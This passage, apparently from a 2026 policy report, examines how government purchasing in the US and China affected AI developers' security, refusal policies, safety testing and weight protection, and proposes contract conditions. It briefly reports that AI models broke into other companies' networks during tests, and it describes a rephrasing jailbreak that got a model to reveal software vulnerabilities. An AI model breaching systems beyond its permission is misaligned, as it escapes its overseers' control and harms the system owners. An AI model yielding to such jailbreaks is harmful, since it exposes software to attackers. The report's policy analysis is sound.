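That doesn't show that the state caused the difference, since private companies also buy local installations and Zhipu's founders may have preferred business customers from the start. Baidu's models for State Grid and the data centre of the Ministry of Emergency Management are clearer examples of state influence, because the buyers ordered them. SenseTime's retreat from city contracts is weaker evidence, because the boom in generative AI was also drawing the company away.

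DeepSeek's models suit a military buyer, although no sale is known to have shaped them. PLA researchers value how little computing power the models need, according to the Jamestown Foundation. This matters on a ship or drone with limited electricity. One paper from a military university claims that DeepSeek's design uses roughly 40 percent less energy in training than GPT-4-class models. But DeepSeek had reason to economise anyway, because American export controls limited its supply of chips and low prices attracted customers. It had also released R1 before the dozens of military tenders that named its models in 2025.

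Police forces are trying out DeepSeek for video surveillance, but they mostly use it for drafting documents and other basic tasks. A general-purpose model can already do these tasks, so police forces give DeepSeek little reason to build a version for them. Hardware suppliers have more reason to adapt. The military supplier 100 Trust, for example, advertises its domestic components as a key selling point.

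### Who gets the extra security?

Government work has led developers to take security measures that few private customers would request, such as Anthropic's Top Secret clearance and OpenAI's use of cleared staff. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) also says that the company offers its models to the military only through the cloud and doesn't install them on "edge devices" (equipment such as drones and field computers). That restriction keeps the weights out of equipment that an enemy could capture.

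Like FedRAMP's controls, these measures protect only the government's copy of a model. If a developer keeps n copies of the same weights, copy i has a probability p_i of theft in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least one copy is

P = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n).

If the chance of theft is 5 percent for a commercial copy of a model and 0.1 percent for a classified copy with the same weights, the total chance is about 5.1 percent. The classified copy is very secure, but adding it slightly increases the risk. If the developer halves the risk to the commercial copy, the total falls to about 2.6 percent. The Pentagon therefore protects a model's weights from theft only if the developer applies stricter security to its other copies too.

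Developers have improved company-wide security, but mostly for reasons set out in their own safety policies. On the day Google dropped its weapons pledge, it updated its Frontier Safety Framework, its voluntary rules for managing severe risks from its models. The update recommended where the company most needed to protect model weights from theft. Anthropic tightened protection of its weights in May 2025 under its own Responsible Scaling Policy, because it could no longer rule out that its newest model would help people build dangerous weapons. Neither company presented its measures as a condition of a sale.

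Government work may bring some benefits to the rest of a company. In October 2024 OpenAI hired Dane Stuckey, who had run information security at Palantir, as its security chief. Fortune (2024) discussed the appointment alongside OpenAI's growing defence work, but acknowledged that the two might be unrelated. An experienced security chief would be valuable to OpenAI even without a government contract.

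The dispute with Anthropic changed the Pentagon's behaviour as well as the developers', leading it to speed up access to its classified networks. New suppliers say joining now takes less than three months, compared with 18 months or longer before the break with Anthropic, according to a Reuters report carried in Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. Officials may have removed needless delays, or they may be checking less.

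Theft is hardly an issue for Chinese open-weight models. Local installation protects the office's documents instead.

### Refusals and filters

The best-supported effect of procurement on model behaviour is that developers have relaxed restrictions for government users. Fewer refusals do not necessarily make a model less safe. An analyst who asks Claude to summarise an intercepted bomb plot has a legitimate reason, and refusing the request would protect nobody. But the change could be dangerous if it also made the model more willing to help plan an attack.

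Anthropic says that Claude Gov went through the same rigorous safety testing as its other models, but its announcement includes no test results. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model refuses less often only in harmless cases.

In February 2026 OpenAI lifted many of its usual restrictions for the Pentagon's GenAI.mil site but kept some safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*. Google and xAI made similar agreements. Procurement is very likely the cause, because the timing is close and few private customers could expect such terms.

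Google reportedly went further for classified work. It told Bloomberg that it had amended its Pentagon contract (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026), but it has not published the text. The technology news site The Information reported that Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The contract also says that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. No outsider has shown which filters, if any, Google has changed.

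*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (Axios, 2026) contrasts Google with OpenAI, which says it retains "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would not force the company to override a model's refusal, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also claims that other developers have reduced their models' guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies instead. It did not name those developers, and it had a commercial interest in making the comparison.

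Documents released in September 2026 cast some doubt on OpenAI's account. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". The phrase appears in an amendment to OpenAI's prototype agreement. OpenAI says that the amendment was a draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it.

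The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the amendment was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. A separate document shows that OpenAI signed some version of the amendment on 6 February.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is correct, and the two have opposite implications for procurement as a lever. If OpenAI is right, a developer refused a demand to weaken its model's safeguards and the Pentagon bought the model anyway. If the released text is the signed version, the Pentagon got a developer to promise a model that would rarely refuse.

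All of these changes apply to government versions or settings, and there is no good evidence that they made the public versions of Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT more permissive. This separation limits the harm to other users, but it also shows that a developer can easily satisfy a government buyer without changing its main product.

### Political neutrality and content control

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in the autumn of 2025, a few months after Trump's order against buying ideologically biased models. OpenAI's October test used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, and the company reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias than their predecessors.

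Anthropic followed in November with a test made up of 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair makes the same request from opposing political positions, such as an essay in favour of one party's health policy and another in favour of the other party's. Another model grades whether Claude engages equally well with both. The method can catch a model that writes a full essay for one side and a reluctant paragraph for the other, but it depends on the grader being neutral.

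The timing is consistent with the order having prompted the tests, and a published test helps a company that has to show agencies its model is neutral. But both tests came out before the White House told agencies in December how to apply the order, so they were not yet a condition of sale. Chatbots also have private users of every political persuasion, and Anthropic says it has trained Claude in even-handedness since early 2024. The order may have encouraged the companies to publish, but there is only weak evidence that it changed how their models answer.

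Content control in Chinese models is even easier to explain without government buying, because the law requires it of public chatbots whether or not the state buys them. The DeepSeek models that foreigners download have much of the same political training. Buyers such as Minhang district can order extra filters from an integrator without DeepSeek or Alibaba having to change a model.

### Safety testing

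The four prototype agreements required the developers to do some safety work. The agreements scheduled "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which companies would predict the dangers of their upcoming models so that the Pentagon could prepare. These exercises could give officials an early warning they would not otherwise receive.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, doubts the value of this arrangement. She told The Intercept that developers' forecasts have offered little evidence and tend to emphasise risks that benefit the companies, such as an AI arms race. A company also has a conflict of interest when it tells a customer how dangerous its own product is. Forecasts are therefore no substitute for independent tests, which would largely avoid that problem.

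The Pentagon has disclosed little about its own testing. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the military's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that a defence official should have been more straightforward about working with the four developers to understand how they test and attack their own models. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether government purchases led to more testing or less.

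In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. By early August, the White House was working with developers on secret safety measures, and companies were pitching ideas "to keep federal contracts flowing", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). This is the most direct sign that fear of losing sales can push developers towards more safety. But the break-ins and the prospect of new laws also gave the companies strong reasons to act.

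Some of the most extensive testing was not tied to a sale. Before Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations helped it attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). At the time, Anthropic was in court over its exclusion from Pentagon work.

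### A stronger lever

The government got a much faster response from Anthropic in June 2026 by using export controls. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received an order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees and those living in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone late that day.

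Officials had apparently learned of a jailbreak for Fable. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reportedly found that Fable would reveal software vulnerabilities if a user rephrased a question, and told the White House (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*). Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal for a model built to write secure code.

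The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic worked far more slowly than the export order. More than three months after the designation, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Claude, and Anthropic still had both of its exceptions. A company that accepts the loss of business can refuse a contract, but refusing an export order is illegal. The order also applied to models used by hundreds of millions of people, most of whom had no connection to the government.

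The export order was powerful but imprecise. It made Anthropic withdraw two products, but withdrawing a product doesn't make it safer. Anthropic had already begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to help detect jailbreaks, so the order didn't cause that precaution. Anthropic said that the government gave only verbal evidence of the problem, and that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

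The government later lifted the restrictions and Anthropic restored the models, but its prospectus warns that similar actions could follow, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A developer that expects another order may invest more in resisting jailbreaks, or it may try harder to stay on good terms with officials. Neither response would be an effect of procurement, even if it came while the company was negotiating a government contract.

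### How the cases compare

The last column rates the evidence that purchases caused each change, not how important the change was.

| Change | Country | Timing | Main rival explanation | Evidence of a procurement effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removes its blanket military ban | US | January 2024, during a DARPA project | Broader rewrite of its policy | Fairly strong |
| Google drops its weapons and surveillance pledge | US | February 2025, five months before its Pentagon award | Politics; competitors' policies | Weak |
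| Anthropic builds Claude Gov | US | In Pentagon use by March 2025 | Founders' support for national security work | Strong |
| Cleared staff and isolated deployments | US | 2024–2026 | None obvious | Strong, but mainly for government copies |
| Better protection of the main models' weights | US | 2025 | Developers' own safety policies | Very weak |
| Looser restrictions for military users | US | 2025–2026 | Removal of needless refusals | Strong, though the details are mostly secret |
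| Published tests of political bias | US | October–November 2025, after the July order | Private users; general political pressure | Weak |
| Safety proposals to the White House | US | August 2026 | Break-ins by AI models; possible new laws | Moderate, but the measures are secret |
| Models for local installation | China | 2024–2026 | Private companies' confidential data | Moderate |
| Baidu's models for State Grid and a ministry's data centre | China | By 2025 | None obvious | Fairly strong, but from company publicity |
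| Political content control | China | Since 2023 | Law | Very weak for developers; stronger for integrators |
| Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US | June 2026 | Export order | None |

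## Could purchase conditions make frontier AI safer and more secure?

American agencies have so far asked for little that would make a developer's main model safer or harder to steal. Congress, advocacy groups and the state of California have proposed conditions that could go further. Rules on protecting model weights and reporting security incidents are the most likely to be adopted, because the Pentagon has its own reasons to want them. As of early December 2026, however, no contract was known to bind a developer to any of these proposals.

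### Protecting weights and reporting thefts

Congress has enacted only one of the proposals, Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, which requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Pentagon to give priority to the most capable models. The framework's strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's own computers for military and intelligence work. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigned for the provision, according to its *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*.

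Congress told the Pentagon to build on its scheme for checking contractors' cybersecurity, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Under CMMC, contractors assess themselves for less sensitive work, while outside or government assessors check the rest. The statute contains no estimate of what the new requirements would cost, but the Pentagon must weigh their benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

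Progress seems slow. Congress set no deadline for putting the requirements into contracts, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The first status report was due in mid-June 2026, and that date had passed when the Washington Examiner published *Binders won't stop bullets*, a commentary on the provision. CMMC itself took years to introduce, partly because contractors lobbied to narrow it.

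A Senate bill would fill a gap in GSA's 72-hour reporting rule, which applies only when an incident may compromise government data. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act on 29 September 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that large Pentagon contractors would have to disclose national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days. They would also have to tell the Pentagon who has access to the weights, and certify every 90 days that their information is still accurate.

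The bill covers companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). A company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that has. Each of the Pentagon's four 2025 awards would meet the $100 million threshold if the Pentagon counted the award's ceiling, but not if it counted only the roughly $2 million in recorded commitments.

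Reporting would add little burden for a large developer, since California law already requires it to report critical safety incidents. The bill was before the Senate Armed Services Committee in October. A weaker amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) provided only for voluntary guidance from the Pentagon on insider threats.

### Testing models before release

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed a much stricter condition in a letter to President Trump on 11 May. A frontier developer could win federal contracts only if it had completed a government-designed evaluation and received "a greenlight for release". The rule would apply to developers that spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the previous year or earned at least $500 million a year from AI. Testers would check whether models had dangerous cyber capabilities or could help with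 chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would develop the methods, perhaps with help from the national laboratories.

The letter gives no cost estimate. The biggest cost to the developer would probably be delay. Anthropic takes in about $5.6 billion a month at its third-quarter pace. If a new model would raise sales by 5 percent, releasing it a month late would cost about $280 million in revenue.

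A greenlight would also give officials power over a company they might be fighting in court, so the letter suggests that reviewers should step aside when their agency is in a dispute with the developer. In 2026 that rule might have excluded the National Security Agency from reviewing Anthropic's models, because it is part of the Pentagon.

Under the June 2026 executive order, developers can already choose to give government evaluators up to 30 days' access before releasing a model to other trusted partners. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, describes three ways to turn this into a condition of sale:

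- Congress could pass a purchasing law. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, for example, made agencies buy technology that people with disabilities can use.
- The White House could instruct agencies to change their contract terms, as it did for political bias.
- An agency could simply give a better score to bidders that took part.

The scoring advantage could become a requirement, though it looks mild. FedRAMP began as guidance on cloud security, became necessary in practice for selling cloud services to agencies, and later became part of federal law. Tillipman objects that the new review relies on a classified benchmark, which outsiders can't examine or easily challenge. She would rather have CAISI publish a common method, accredit outside assessors, and keep only the details of threats secret.

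Publishing a safety framework would be the easiest condition to meet. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for these frameworks. A government agency could instead ask its suppliers for such a framework as a condition of purchase. CSET's *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* had earlier considered how procurement rules could hold suppliers to good development practices. California already makes frontier developers file safety frameworks, so a buyer that only asked for a copy would change very little. The condition would matter more if an assessor had to confirm that the company followed its framework.

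### Public buyers that have tried something similar

California has gone further than any other American state in using its purchases to influence AI companies. On 30 March 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new certifications for AI vendors. In *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026), his office promised to "raise the bar" for these companies.

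California's executive order on AI might require vendors to explain how they prevent the spread of illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, reduce harmful bias, and protect civil rights, according to Mondaq's *California Publishes Executive Order On AI* (2026). None of these areas covers the theft of model weights or a model's ability to help build weapons. The recommendations were due by 28 July, but no final certification was known by early December. The order does not change existing contracts.

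Another part of the order could weaken federal influence. California's chief information security officer must review new federal designations of companies as supply chain risks. If the officer considers a designation improper, the state will issue guidance so that its agencies can keep buying from the company. Federal and state buyers may therefore put conflicting pressure on the same developer.

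California is also developing outside checks, but through regulation rather than procurement. The California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the state to publish criteria for independent verification organisations by 1 May 2027. Governor Newsom also asked for advice by 16 November 2026 on whether to place verifiers inside developers' laboratories and whether to require a "kill switch" for frontier models. If the state accredits competent verifiers, other governments could require vendors to use them.

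China's nearest equivalent is the October 2025 guidelines, which cover more than content but leave testing and security to the government office that runs the model. They don't require a developer to test its main model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it.

### Could contracts enforce the White House accord?

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text, much of which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to four layers of control:

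1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*. The signatories accept only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

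An agency could nonetheless write the four commitments into a contract without a new statute. The Pentagon did something similar in October with standard contract language on political neutrality. Under that language, compliance is a material requirement, and a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that its model may have broken the rules, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. A clause on the accord could give a developer a similar deadline to fix a problem that its auditor had found.

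The clause would have to be much more precise than the accord, which, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*, names no common auditor or testing method. It would need to specify who chooses the auditor, what standard the auditor applies, and which records the auditor can see. It would also have to require that the findings go to the agency, because under the accord they go to the company's own board.

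Contracts would reach a different group of companies than the accord does. Of the eight suppliers the Pentagon cleared for its classified networks in May, the accord covers only Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (through xAI). Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Reflection did not sign the accord but would have to accept the clause to win contracts that include it. Meta signed the accord but gives its Llama weights away, so a federal contractor could use Llama without Meta accepting the clause.

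A government clause might also reduce the companies' antitrust risk. The signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, which could raise antitrust concerns, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If an agency set the standard instead, the companies would have less need to agree on one.

The main obstacle is political. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. As of early December, no agency was known to have written the accord into a contract. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force must report on AI's risks and opportunities by early February 2027, and could recommend writing the accord into contracts.

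### Do developers want the sale enough?

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms despite threats to much of its other business, so a developer could turn down an expensive safety condition too.

But Anthropic refused on principle, whereas a security requirement mostly costs money. No leading developer says it wants its model weights poorly protected against theft. Developers also hope for larger federal sales later, and Tucker reported that in August 2026 they were offering the White House safety ideas to keep their contracts.

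The size of the purchase matters a lot. Suppose a developer would have to spend an extra $200 million a year to protect every copy of its weights to the government's standard, and makes a 30 percent profit on government sales before the cost of this security. In one case, a single agency offers $100 million a year, the most that the Pentagon could spend on average under one of its 2025 awards. In the other, all federal agencies adopt the same condition and together buy $1 billion a year.

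| | One agency | All federal buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Annual sales | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Profit on those sales (R) | $30 million | $300 million |
| Cost of the security (C) | $200 million | $200 million |
| Developer's decision | Refuse | Accept |

To cover security costs of $200 million a year at a 30% profit margin, the developer needs annual federal sales of at least about $667 million ($200 million ÷ 0.3). Recorded spending is far below that. A single agency could pay for the security itself, but it would have to add $170 million a year to a $100 million contract.

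The example leaves out other business that depends on the government (S). If the condition also covered models that contractors use in federal work, the sales at stake could be much larger. Developers also have their own reasons to protect their weights. If this developer already planned to spend $180 million of the $200 million, the condition would cost it only $20 million. One agency's contract would then be enough to justify complying, but the government would be responsible for only a tenth of the improvement.

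### Would the condition reach the main model?

A developer can often satisfy a government buyer with a separate version, as vendors did under the federal networking mandate. In the example above, a secure facility for the government's copy might cost $10 million a year. The developer would gladly accept the single agency's contract at that cost, but a thief could still steal the main model.

Separate versions have drawbacks for the government too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* warned that GSA's first draft clause could force companies into "federal-only product forks", reduce the number of suppliers, slow updates and raise prices.

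The remedy is to attach the condition to the company or to the weights, wherever they are. The Banks–Gillibrand bill addresses a contractor's security practices, and ARI's testing rule identifies developers by their spending and revenue. Section 1513 covers AI systems that the Pentagon acquires and "all associated components" of their development, including weights, source code and training data. The Pentagon could read this to include the developer's research computers. But a newer model that the Pentagon hasn't bought would probably not be covered, even though it would be more valuable to a thief.

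Companies sometimes voluntarily extend a federal condition to all their customers. After Section 508's accessibility rules, vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into their main products than to maintain separate federal versions, according to Tillipman. Weight security seems less likely to spread this way, because every additional data centre needs its own guards, controls and monitoring, while accessibility features cost little to copy into another version.

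### Can officials check compliance?

Most agencies can't test a frontier model themselves, and the government has few specialists. CAISI has completed more than 40 assessments, but Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that the center's $15 million budget is too small to test models reliably and systematically. Third Way wants vetting to be mandatory for every frontier model, not voluntary. Some public buyers also struggle to keep track of their own AI. California's government admitted in 2026 to using high-risk systems it had failed to report the year before, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026).

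Agencies could rely on outside assessors, as they already do for cloud security. This works only if the assessors are independent and competent. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor will be tempted to hire a lenient one. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones. He has a commercial interest in such rules, but the problem he describes is real. Accrediting auditors would help, and so would letting the agency choose the auditor.

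Some conditions are easier to check than others. An assessor can find out who is able to copy a model's weights, inspect the access logs and hire hackers to attempt a theft. Tests of a model's behaviour are less conclusive, because a model that passes may still fail in a situation that nobody tried. Incident reporting is harder still to verify, since an assessor may not know what a company has left out. But a false certification could make the company liable under the False Claims Act.

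### Does the government want safety more than speed?

Hegseth's AI strategy openly ranks speed above alignment, and a buyer with those priorities can make models less safe. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that the ban on refusals in GSA's first draft clause would make companies disable safety guardrails that got in the government's way.

The Pentagon has also moved faster on political neutrality than on security. By October 2026 it had contract language on neutrality, but none was known for the security requirements under Section 1513. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the White House had set a deadline for the neutrality rules, while Congress set none for putting the security requirements into contracts.

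Speed conflicts with some kinds of safety much more than with others. A rival that steals an American model gains the results of years of research while spending almost nothing, so even an official who cares only about winning a race with China has a reason to protect the weights. Lawfare identifies cybersecurity as an area where the Pentagon and Congress appear to agree. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defence act contains both a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models rapidly.

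Testing before release faces more resistance because it can delay or block a model. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter on access to AI models warned that an opaque review could make American developers overcautious and drive customers to Chinese models. Publishing the test standards would reduce that danger because developers would know what they had to pass, but it would not resolve the dispute over refusals.
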